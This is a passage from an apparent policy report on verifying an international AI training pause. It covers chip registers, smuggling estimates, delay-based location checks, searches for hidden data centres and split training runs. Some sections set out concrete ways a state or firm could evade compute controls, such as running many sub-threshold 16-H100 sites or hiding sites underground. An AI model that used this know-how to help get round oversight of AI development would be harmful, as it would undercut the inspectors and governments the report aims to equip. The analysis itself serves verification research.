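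Most of the world's AI chips could be located through a few large owners. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of them at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, and the US government could order these five American companies to list their buildings. Smaller owners are harder to trace, but Koopmanschap and Barten think analysts could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips, which would leave around a million with no known owner. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. That bound holds only if the known owners declare all their chips, and the inspectors are trying to establish whether they do. To find buildings that hold undeclared chips, inspectors would need satellites, power records and informants.

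### Chips bought before the start date

If the register of new chips works, a state can hide only the chips it had before the register began. A government that expects to cheat therefore has good reason to buy chips before then, and negotiations would give it plenty of warning.

Companies have bought computing hardware ahead of export rules, whether or not they meant to evade them. By mid-2022, before the United States first restricted advanced AI chips, the Chinese trading firm High-Flyer had acquired more than 10,000 Nvidia A100s, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. An A100 has about a third of the computing power of an H100, but High-Flyer's stock could have completed a 10^24 FLOP training run in about nine days. In March 2025, as another US rule approached, Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia, up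 from $402 million a year earlier. Tom's Hardware noted that Malaysia might be building a cloud industry or serving as a conduit to China. Inspectors who saw a surge in purchases before a pause would also struggle to tell whether the buyers meant to evade it.

A hoard also becomes more useful as algorithms improve, because the same chips can reach a given capability sooner. Wear makes it less useful, but AI chips generally last several years.

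The best remedy is probably to count purchases from well before the talks began. Negotiators could ask each state to account for every chip that manufacturers sold into it over, say, the previous four years. This is easier than it sounds, because sales have grown so fast that chips sold in the last two years provide most of the computing power in existence. Foreign sellers hold the records for imported chips, so the importing state can't alter them, but a state could alter the records for chips made at home.

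### Following new chips from the factory

New chips are much easier to count than old ones. Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 plants fabricate advanced AI chips. TSMC makes most of the chips and dominates the packaging step that joins processor and memory. Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative to TSMC for packaging at comparable scale. The three suppliers of high-bandwidth memory are SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

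This concentration lets inspectors count the same chips in several ways. If a chip needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory and the three suppliers delivered eight million stacks for it, no more than a million of those chips can exist. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a public version of this check. It converts estimated chip sales into the memory, packaging and wafers those chips required, then compares the totals with estimated supply. A factory that under-reported its output would have to get its suppliers to under-report as well.

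Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is currently infeasible because of its size and complexity. If the compute threshold fell far enough for simpler chips to matter, a secret factory would become more realistic, though still easier to find than the data centres its chips could fill. Stealing enough chips in transit would also get easier as the number needed for a violation fell.

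China is the main exception to this concentration, because Huawei designs AI chips that the Chinese company SMIC can manufacture. Huawei's output is small next to Nvidia's, at 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025 against 2.96 million, according to Voronoi. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would produce less than 4% of Nvidia's computing power this year. The bottleneck is memory, and if Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* used very generous assumptions about Huawei's factories and reached similar shares of 5% in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's share falls because Nvidia is growing faster, but Huawei is growing too. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reports that the company expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue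 this year, up from $7.5 billion.

These shares, which analysts quote to show that China cannot catch up with the United States, are much less reassuring for a pause, because a pause depends on the absolute number of chips. In late 2025, Huawei was making enough chips every ten weeks for a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would take 29 days to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. If China stayed outside a pause, it could make the chips in its own factories and finish such a run in a little over three months. Even 1% of Nvidia's quarterly output in late 2025 would be about 30,000 H100-equivalents, enough for thirty clusters of 1,000 that could each pass 10^24 FLOP within a month.

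The participants could slow China's chip production by keeping foreign memory and manufacturing equipment out of the country, but they couldn't stop it. They would also have to check who is really behind the orders at their own factories. Some of Huawei's chips in 2024 came from TSMC, and US authorities opened an investigation into how that happened, according to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). If China joined the pause, inspectors would need the same access to SMIC and the Chinese memory makers as to TSMC and its suppliers.

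### What export controls have let through

The closest thing to a real test of a hardware limit is the US attempt to keep advanced chips out of China. The Commerce Department restricted them in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. CNAS, a US think tank, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Smuggled chips would then make up 1 to 40% of the AI training capacity China acquired that year, with a median of 10%.

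The estimate comes from a simulation run many times with different guesses for the uncertain quantities. It covers the two routes CNAS considers most likely. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers in third countries and send them on. In the other, a real cloud company abroad acts as a front, buying in bulk from server makers and re-exporting part of the order. Many of the figures for order sizes and numbers of front companies come from news reports. CNAS also found 132 online listings for restricted chips in China. The sellers' claimed stocks implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

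Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extended the count through 2025 and reached a higher figure. It made one estimate of the total from chips leaving legitimate supply chains and another from the resale market inside China, then blended the two. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk built on the CNAS model and reached an estimate between the earlier figure and Epoch's.

| Estimate | Period | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
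|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

These three estimates all draw on the same CNAS work and much of the same journalism, so they are not independent. The largest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The total would be eight times as high if the true rate were 10% rather than 80%, and the evidence doesn't show which is closer.

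Epoch AI's median estimate is about 3% of the world's stock but roughly a third of China's. A leak that looks tolerable as a share of world production can still supply a large national programme.

The known cases add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for nearly 90% of that. In one, the US Justice Department charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through a front company. According to the indictment, servers worth $510 million reached China, and Epoch AI reads other passages as suggesting that at least half of all the chips did. The other large case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI says it is possible that none of the missing 50,000 went to China.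 C4ADS (2026) traced chip shipments through six months of government records and found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have Chinese ties, hidden behind a network of companies. Police in Singapore arrested three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million.

These cases give an inspector a reason to start with the big intermediaries. The subtraction used in the balance sheet above showed that Megaspeed had processors missing, but not where they were. Customs records produce similar leads. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI says this is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

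CNAS calculates that smugglers probably made $140 million in profit from just three reported cases. At the time, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, had only about $55 million a year for enforcement. The White House has since requested much larger budgets for the whole bureau, most recently $450 million for fiscal year 2027.

The rules also kept changing. In April 2025 the US government began requiring licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. It lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports. On 8 December the US government announced that it would allow sales of the more powerful H200. Exporters must show that these sales will not reduce supply to American customers, and Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that shipments had stalled. While H20 sales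 were legal, China imported enough of the chips to match the computing power of about 220,000 H100s. A chip's legal status could therefore depend on the month it crossed the border, which is a reason to record the date of sale in any register.

### Checking location by signal delay

Many smuggled chips start out somewhere they are allowed to be, so checking them at the point of sale isn't enough. One proposal is to have chips prove their location over the internet. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a private key (a secret number stored inside it) and sends back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip is at most 100 × t kilometres from the server. If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives the reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres of the city and therefore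 outside China.

An operator can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but cannot make the signal travel faster. A quick reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is near the server, while a slow one proves very little. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location, though usually not to a particular building.

This all depends on the chip's private key staying secret. Anyone who extracted it could have another device answer in the chip's place while the real chip was somewhere else. Nvidia's H100 already has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart think existing chips are probably not secure against the most capable states. They estimated in 2024 that new chips with better protection would take at least two years. Adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof casing to existing chips might be quicker. They thought this would take one to two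 years to develop and another year to produce and fit. But someone has to find the old chips before retrofitting them, so this does little about hidden stockpiles.

Delay checks also require a chip to be switched on and connected. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, notes that they reveal little while chips are being shipped or stored before installation. This is a serious gap because goods in transit are easy to divert. A chip that never responds may be in a crate, broken, or running somewhere without a connection. Avellar suggests using delay checks as a cheap first filter and, when something looks wrong, sending inspectors or asking for a live video tour. A video tour is less reliable than an inspection because the operator can stage it or fake it with AI.

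As of July 2026, location checks were not generally required for exported chips. Avellar considers them feasible within about a year, at relatively low cost, using security features that chips already have. Exporters could adopt them voluntarily, or BIS could make them a condition of an export licence, as CNAS had recommended a year earlier. Independent auditors could also run them, but the US has no system for accrediting those auditors. Avellar argues that a check can be worth having even if a determined smuggler could beat it, because it raises the cost of smuggling. This is persuasive for export controls, but a pause meant to prevent even one dangerous training run would need more reliable checks.

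### Renting chips that stay where they are

A chip can be where it is supposed to be and still be used by the wrong customer. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Fortune (2025). They planned to build AI models on Nvidia servers there and take the models home, and a location check on the chips would not have caught them.

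Most such use requires no travel and breaks no law. Tan (2026) explains in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, a Carnegie Endowment article, that Chinese companies may legally rent advanced US chips over the internet, even in data centres inside the United States. In December 2025 the Chinese company Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. A B200 has somewhat more than twice the computing power of an H100, so this is about 35,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in under three months. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates exclude all of this, so they understate how much restricted hardware Chinese developers can use.

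Tan doubts that every chip rental matters. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, which Tan considers enough to fine-tune frontier models but far too few to train new ones. That view is reasonable if the concern is competition at the frontier, but under a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a run on the same chips could pass the limit in less than a week.

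The US government could close part of this gap by attaching conditions to chips it licenses for foreign data centres, but it has generally chosen not to. It has less power over rentals of chips in the United States, because selling chips to a company operating there isn't an export. The Remote Access Security Act would treat remote use as an export in both cases. By May 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a revised version, after an earlier one stalled in the Senate. If it became law, cloud companies would have to find out who their customers really are, which is difficult when a customer uses shell companies or spreads its work over several providers.

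For a pause, the register would have to record large users as well as owners, and add up what each user rents in different places. Rental does help verification in one way, because inspectors can reach chips that a foreign developer rents in a participating country. They could not reach the same chips if the developer bought them and installed them in a country outside the pause.

### How an agreed pause would differ

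Export controls bind the seller, but China's government has not accepted them. Epoch AI notes that selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so the resellers in these estimates could advertise openly. Under an agreed pause, China would have to make undeclared possession a crime, open its customs records and admit inspectors. If it did this sincerely, it could suppress most of the trade that CNAS and Epoch AI describe, so the smuggling figures overstate how much to expect in that case.

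They may be too optimistic for a government that signs and then cheats. Analysts found much of the smuggling because nobody in China had a strong reason to hide it. Sellers posted photographs, brokers talked to reporters, and Chinese customs officers recorded servers that Malaysia had not recorded as exports. A state running a secret programme would keep its chips off the market and out of the trade statistics. It could also divert chips from its own factories or declared sites, without using brokers who label shipments as tea or toys.

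Third countries would matter under either arrangement. In 2025 the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025), and the Malaysian government said it would tighten its rules. Tan expects host countries to resist further US demands that drive away customers. They might accept the same checks more readily under an agreement they had joined.

Export controls are also an incomplete test of a pause between the United States and China, because they have never required the United States to show a rival where its own chips are. About 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, and about 10% in China. Most of the counting would therefore take place in American data centres, and China would have to be satisfied with the result.

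## Searching for undeclared data centres and split training runs

Chip records can show that hardware is missing, but not which building it is in. To find the building, inspectors look for things a data centre needs, such as electricity, cooling, equipment and staff. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a site with 10,000 H100s must remove about 10 megawatts of heat while running. States can look for some of these signs with national technical means, which are their own satellites, sensors and intelligence, used without the other side's permission. Other evidence, such as electricity records, is hard to get without the suspected state's help.

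### Satellites, records and people

The best public example of satellite searching is Epoch AI's map of large AI data centres. According to its *Methodology*, analysts usually start with a lead, such as a news report, company statement or building permit, and then study satellite images of the area. They distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory by the combination of cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they scanned images of the county until they saw a large area of freshly cleared land. They confirmed the find by comparing the buildings with a known Amazon site in Indiana.

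The analysts also use cooling equipment to estimate how much hardware a site could hold. They count the cooling units and their fans, estimate how much heat these can remove, and convert that into power and then into chips. They expect their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure 80% of the time. But they have to recognise the equipment first. Their model initially gave 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard data centres can each hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

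Epoch AI's map of data centres covered an estimated 15% of the world's AI compute in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI put the figure at 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Most of the remaining compute is probably in sites that nobody is hiding. The project gives priority to the largest data centres, and most of those on its map are in the United States, where local governments often publish permits online. An intelligence agency with more staff and secret sources could find more. Still, many of Epoch AI's finds began with a document or news report, and a state with a secret site would try to prevent both.

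Thermal images can help show whether a site is running. The satellite company SatVu says its images have a resolution of 3.5 metres by day and night, and that a future set of satellites could pass over a site up to 20 times a day, DataCentreNews UK reports. A building for 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres, which would fill about 160 pixels in a SatVu image. It would fill only a fifth of one pixel in a thermal image from the older Landsat-8 satellite, whose pixels are 100 metres across. SatVu's figures are a vendor's claims, and a hot roof could also belong to a factory.

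Electricity records can reveal the high, nearly constant load typical of data centres, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smelters, paper mills, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines have the same pattern. In the US alone, officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts. A 2023 estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, and probably misses many in China. Inspectors could work through a list of that length. For data centres above 0.1 megawatts the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000, and these are hard to pick out among millions of ordinary business customers. The method also depends on utilities handing over their records, which don't include sites that generate their own electricity.

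*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) also suggests tracking suppliers and payments. Leads would include a surge in AI hardware imports to a region whose declared data centres don't need it, and an unusually large payment to a chip maker. The paper cites a case from the early 2010s in which a bank's report of suspicious transactions exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. Purchase records could help even if a state had a stock of untraced old chips, because a new site would still need cooling units, transformers and generators.

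Finally, people who work at a site, deliver to it or live nearby could report it. To encourage them, Wasil and colleagues recommend rewards, legal protection and anonymous ways to report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch received $83 million between them. Because a state could stop its employees from contacting anyone abroad, Wasil and colleagues also suggest that inspectors interview staff regularly and in person.

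The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know the secret. If each person has a 0.5% chance per year of telling a foreign government, the chance that at least one of 20 people talks within a year is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 10%. With 200 people, it is 63% in one year and 87% over two. The 0.5% is illustrative and could be far too high for a state programme that punishes leaks severely. But small sites need fewer staff, so informants, like satellites, become less useful as sites shrink.

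### How detection depends on size

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that these signs weaken as sites get smaller. A site with 10,000 H100s usually uses an array of cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant, which looks odd next to a building of only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A site with 100 H100s fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary-looking air conditioning.

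The table shows the chances of detecting a site of each size and how long a training run there would take, again assuming 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation.

| Site, in H100-equivalents | Power | Detection if nobody hides the site | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | reliable | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | mostly works | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
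| 1,000 | 1 MW | much harder | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | no distinctive outward sign | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |

Sites of any size are harder to detect if a state deliberately hides them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searchers cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although 100,000 would be difficult to hide. They consider this range very uncertain because public information doesn't show what intelligence agencies can detect by combining all their methods.

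A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would break a ban at 10^24 FLOP within three days of starting a training run. Searchers would have no realistic chance of finding it that quickly, so they would have to detect it while the state was building or equipping it, which usually takes months. Under a ban at 10^26 FLOP, they would also have 290 days after the run began. A site with 1,000 H100s, which is much harder to detect, would pass 10^24 FLOP in a month but take eight years to pass 10^26. Searching therefore enforces a high limit far better than a low one, which helps only if models trained below the high limit are safe.

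The evidence for a dividing line at 10,000 H100s is thin. The satellite evidence comes from a single program, published by Joshua Clymer in 2025, that classifies satellite images by whether they show a data centre. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four smaller ones, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are too few to show that small sites are undetectable, because a program that recognised half of such sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so nobody knows where in that range the program starts to fail.

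Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites. Their figure has some independent support, since large cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. But the test was easier because it did not include sites that a state had tried to hide. Recognising a data centre in a chosen image is also easier than finding one somewhere in a large country.

As hardware improves, searchers who can still only detect sites above 10 megawatts will also miss more computing power per site. If new chips do twice as much computation per watt as the H100, a 10-megawatt site will hold the equivalent of 20,000 H100s instead of 10,000 and finish each training run in half the time.

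### Why independent methods help most

Wasil and colleagues recommend combining several search methods, so that one can find what another misses. How much this helps depends on whether the methods fail for the same reasons. If each has a 50% chance of finding a hidden site and they fail independently, the probability that at least one of n methods finds it is 1 − 0.5^n.

Now suppose that half of the hidden sites are badly hidden and half well hidden, and that each method has a 90% chance of finding a badly hidden site and a 10% chance of finding a well-hidden one. Each method still finds half of all sites on average, but n methods together now find a site with probability 1 − (0.1^n + 0.9^n)/2.

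| Number of methods | Chance of detection if they fail independently | Chance of detection if the same sites defeat them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 59% |
| 3 | 88% | 64% |
| 5 | 97% | 70% |

The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why a fifth method may add very little. Satellites, aircraft and thermal cameras all record the outside of a building, so a site that looks normal from outside can escape detection by all three. Informants and chip inventories add more because they don't depend on the building's appearance. But they aren't fully independent of the other methods, since a state that hides buildings well is probably also good at controlling its staff and paperwork.

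Combining methods also shortens the list of places to visit. If one method wrongly flags 1% of 100,000 ordinary buildings, inspectors have 1,000 false leads. If a second method has the same error rate and its errors are independent of the first's, both will flag only about 10 of those buildings. So a method that is too unreliable to justify a visit by itself may still help inspectors decide where to apply the next one.

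### Underground, disguised and underwater sites

A state could hide a data centre underground, in an ordinary-looking industrial building, on a military base, or perhaps on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examined a seabed site of 100,000 H100-equivalents and concluded that it was feasible in principle but a much harder way to break an agreement than the alternatives on land.

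Companies have already put servers under water on a far smaller scale. Microsoft kept a 240-kilowatt capsule with 864 servers off Orkney, in Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, and formally ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander runs commercial modules off the island of Hainan. The site that Teague and colleagues studied would need 75 to 100 large capsules and 150 to 200 megawatts, more than 600 times the power that Microsoft's capsule drew. They don't expect power or cooling to be the obstacle, since submarine cables already carry larger loads and seawater removes heat well.

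Maintenance would be much harder. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Someone often has to unplug a part or clean a cable to make a repair. Microsoft reported that its underwater servers failed only one-eighth as often as comparable servers on land, but nobody could repair them until the whole capsule came up. Teague and colleagues expect that sealing the capsules would not prevent faults in the optical links between chips. A rich state could install many spares and accept long delays, but the project would make sense only if secrecy mattered more to it than cost or speed.

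The site would be hard to detect once it was running. In most coastal waters, the heat would disperse before it formed a recognisable warm patch on the surface, except where the water was shallow and calm. The transformers would hum steadily at 100 or 120 hertz, but a listening buoy would probably need to be within 5 to 20 kilometres to detect this, which usually means inside the state's territorial waters. Ships, offshore platforms and wind farms hum at the same frequencies, so a microphone alone could not identify a data centre.

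Construction would be easier to see. Building the capsules takes much the same skill as building full-sized submarines, which only about 14 to 17 countries can do, in a small number of known shipyards. About 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables such a site would need. Analysts can follow these ships by satellite and by their tracking signals, and flag any that stop transmitting. Repair ships would also have to return to the site repeatedly. However, a state might avoid attention by laying the cable before the pause began or alongside commercial work.

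Teague and colleagues think a state would more likely build underground or disguise the site as an ordinary industrial building, because technicians could reach the chips and normal lorries could deliver the equipment. Such a site might be easier to detect once it was running, but its construction would be harder to tell from mining or other building work. Koopmanschap and Barten note that seismic sensors can pick up vibrations from underground cooling equipment. The sensors have to be close by, so they can confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a whole country. The underwater study is therefore only mildly reassuring, because it eases concern about one unusual hiding place but not about the more practical ones.

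### How one run can use many sites

A developer may not need a large site if it can split a training run among many small ones. In ordinary training, thousands of chips each process part of a batch of data, work out how the model's weights should change, and share the result before starting the next batch. This requires extremely fast connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that over a typical home connection, sharing one update to a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about eight days, and the whole training run would take about 5,000 years.

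Low-communication training reduces this traffic by letting each site work alone for longer. Each site trains its own copy of the model on its own share of the data for many steps. The sites then exchange their accumulated changes, average them, and continue from the result. In the study that introduced DiLoCo, a leading method of this kind, sites could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance. Developers can also compress the changes before sending them. In INTELLECT-1, a public run in 2024, the sites worked for about 38 minutes between exchanges.

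But the copies drift apart while the sites work alone, and averaging them wastes some of the computation. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. A simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need about six times as many FLOP as a single data centre to train an equally good model. Low-communication training therefore removes the need for one big building but increases the total amount of hardware needed. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) concludes for a similar reason that controls on chip supply would still work.

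Kryś and colleagues also distinguish between two kinds of training that people often confuse. In what they call distributed training, one organisation controls all the sites, and a government can order it to stop. In decentralised training, members of the public contribute their own chips and no central body is in charge, so there may be nobody to order to stop. Large companies already distribute training between their own data centres, mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* illustrates how a 10-gigawatt run could be spread across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Each site would draw hundreds of megawatts, so it would be easy to find.

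At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training run had used about a thousandth of the computation used for the biggest models. Decentralised runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier models, and would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch AI thinks these projects are unlikely to assemble frontier amounts of compute this decade.

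That is less comforting for a pause, because a pause may set its limit far below the frontier. By May 2026, the largest published run of this type had used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train a model with 72 billion weights. This is almost half of the 10^24 FLOP at which MIRI's draft agreement would ban training. The methods are also improving for ordinary commercial reasons. Google DeepMind (2026) described a version that can train models across distant facilities at internet-scale connection speeds, without new networks between them, and reported that it was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation methods.

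### What a secret split run would cost

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates secret runs on sites that are each too small to register under the draft's rule of 16 H100s. Rahman works at MIRI, which published the draft. The simulated sites have internet connections of 100 megabits per second, slower than the average American download speed. A run may last about two years. At today's pace of progress, a run longer than about four and a half months makes little sense, because a developer who started later with better chips and methods would overtake it. A pause would slow those improvements and make longer runs worthwhile.

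| Limit the run passes | Cost of hardware | Ordinary training that would produce an equally good model |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

The figures in the last column are far lower than those in the first because small sites have too little memory for a large model. A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore has to train a small model on far more data than is efficient. A developer would pay $3.8 billion for a model only as good as one from about 2 × 10^25 FLOP of ordinary training. At Rahman's prices, that buys about 75,000 H100s, which the developer would run for two years. In one building, 10,000 H100s could produce an equally good model in about two months. If the limit is high, inspectors therefore have more reason to worry about one hidden building of moderate size than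 about thousands of tiny sites.

Splitting matters little for the $1.6 million run, which needs only two sites of 16 H100s each. At 8-bit precision and 40% utilisation, one such site would take about two and a half years to reach 10^24 FLOP by itself, not much longer than the simulation allows. The run is cheap because the limit is low and the developer has plenty of time. A developer who feared detection and wanted to finish within six months would need at least four times as much hardware, but that would still cost only about $6 million.

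The simulation's reliability also depends on the size of the run. Rahman took the efficiency losses from experiments with models of at most 16 billion weights and at most 16 copies. The run that passes 10^26 FLOP would use thousands of sites and about 200 times as much computation as the largest published run. The simulation's assumptions that the developer has enough fresh training data and that every site delivers its updates on time also favour the developer. However, the completed 72-billion-weight run did better than several of Rahman's assumptions had predicted. Rahman thinks the finding that split runs can pass the existing and proposed limits is robust, but the exact figures at the top of the range are not. The estimate for 10^24 FLOP needs the least extrapolation, so it is probably the most reliable.

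### Detecting a split run

Searching for buildings is almost useless against such small sites, because 16 H100s, at about 1 kilowatt per chip, draw roughly as much electricity as 13 homes. Rahman therefore compares other measures and recommends the first four in this table.

| Measure | Effectiveness against companies and other private groups | Effectiveness against states |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | high | medium |
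| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | high | low |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | medium | medium |
| Short-notice inspections | medium | medium |
| Caps on internet speed | high | low |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | very low | very low |

Rahman rejects two measures that target the connections between sites. Capping internet speeds would obstruct private groups, but only if the caps were low enough to burden everyone else. Monitoring traffic is unpromising because most of it is encrypted and the sites exchange less data than an average American home connection can carry.

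Tracking chips is more promising, since a split run needs more chips than a run in one place and so leaves a larger gap in the inventory. But inspectors would notice a gap of 75,000 chips only if the inventory were fairly complete, and perhaps a million chips still have no known owner. In the 10^24 FLOP case, inspectors would have to notice that a few dozen chips were missing.

The memory limit makes it harder to train a large model on unregistered sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the institute added it to the draft because the original rule counted only computing speed, so a cluster could stay below the registration threshold and still have several times the memory of 16 H100s. Under the new rule, a cluster also has to be registered if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. According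 to Rahman, this forces the developer to use about five times as many sites for an equally good model, and raises the cost of passing 10^25 FLOP by roughly 50%. The earlier MIRI post said it nearly doubled the cost. The change doesn't affect the $1.6 million run, because sites with 16 H100s still don't have to be registered.

Whistleblowers should be most useful against the largest split runs. MIRI expects a frontier-scale run to involve tens of thousands of sites, each with technicians to install and maintain the equipment, and argues that some of these technicians would be bound to talk. If each person has a 0.5% chance of leaking per year, as assumed earlier, a leak from a group of 2,000 would be practically certain. If ten people ran a couple of small sites, the chance of a leak would be only about 10% over two years.

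The US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report illegal chip exports. Rahman proposes the same for people who report unauthorised training, but rates this measure low against states because one country's law cannot easily protect people who work for another country's secret programme.

Financial investigators would also have a good chance of noticing a private company that secretly spent hundreds of millions of dollars on AI hardware. They would be much less likely to notice $1.6 million, or spending by a state that controls its own banks and customs service.

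Records or equipment found during a short-notice inspection of one site may reveal where the others are. Some newer training methods keep working when sites drop out, so Rahman recommends that inspectors visit all the suspected sites at the same time. To do this, inspectors need the right to enter buildings that the host state says are not data centres. Rahman rates none of these measures as highly effective against a state.

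## Checking what declared chips are used for

Even if inspectors find every large data centre, operators can still use the chips inside for forbidden work. Suppose a state declares 100,000 H100s and says it uses them to serve customers with models trained before the pause. The operator could train a new model on some of them without changing the hardware. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, 1% of the chips (1,000) would complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in 29 days.

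The operator could also keep running an existing model but have it do AI research. A model with 100 billion weights needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. If 1,000 H100s ran it at a tenth of their full speed, they would produce about 500,000 tokens per second, enough for 10,000 copies writing 50 tokens per second each. Since the chips would only be running inference, this would look like ordinary use from outside.

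A lower limit requires a more precise check. At 40% use, the site performs about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP a year. A run of 10^26 FLOP is 8% of that, while a run of 10^24 is 0.08%. A method that can account for the site's work to within 5% could therefore be precise enough for a limit of 10^26 FLOP, but about 60 runs of 10^24 FLOP would fit within its margin of error.

### Measuring power and network traffic

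The least intrusive check is to measure how much electricity the chips use. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 proposed controls for readiness and judged coarse power monitoring deployable now. But a building's total power use doesn't show whether its chips are training AI or doing other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. In April, Ansari knew of no published study of how often power-based detection of training raises false alarms.

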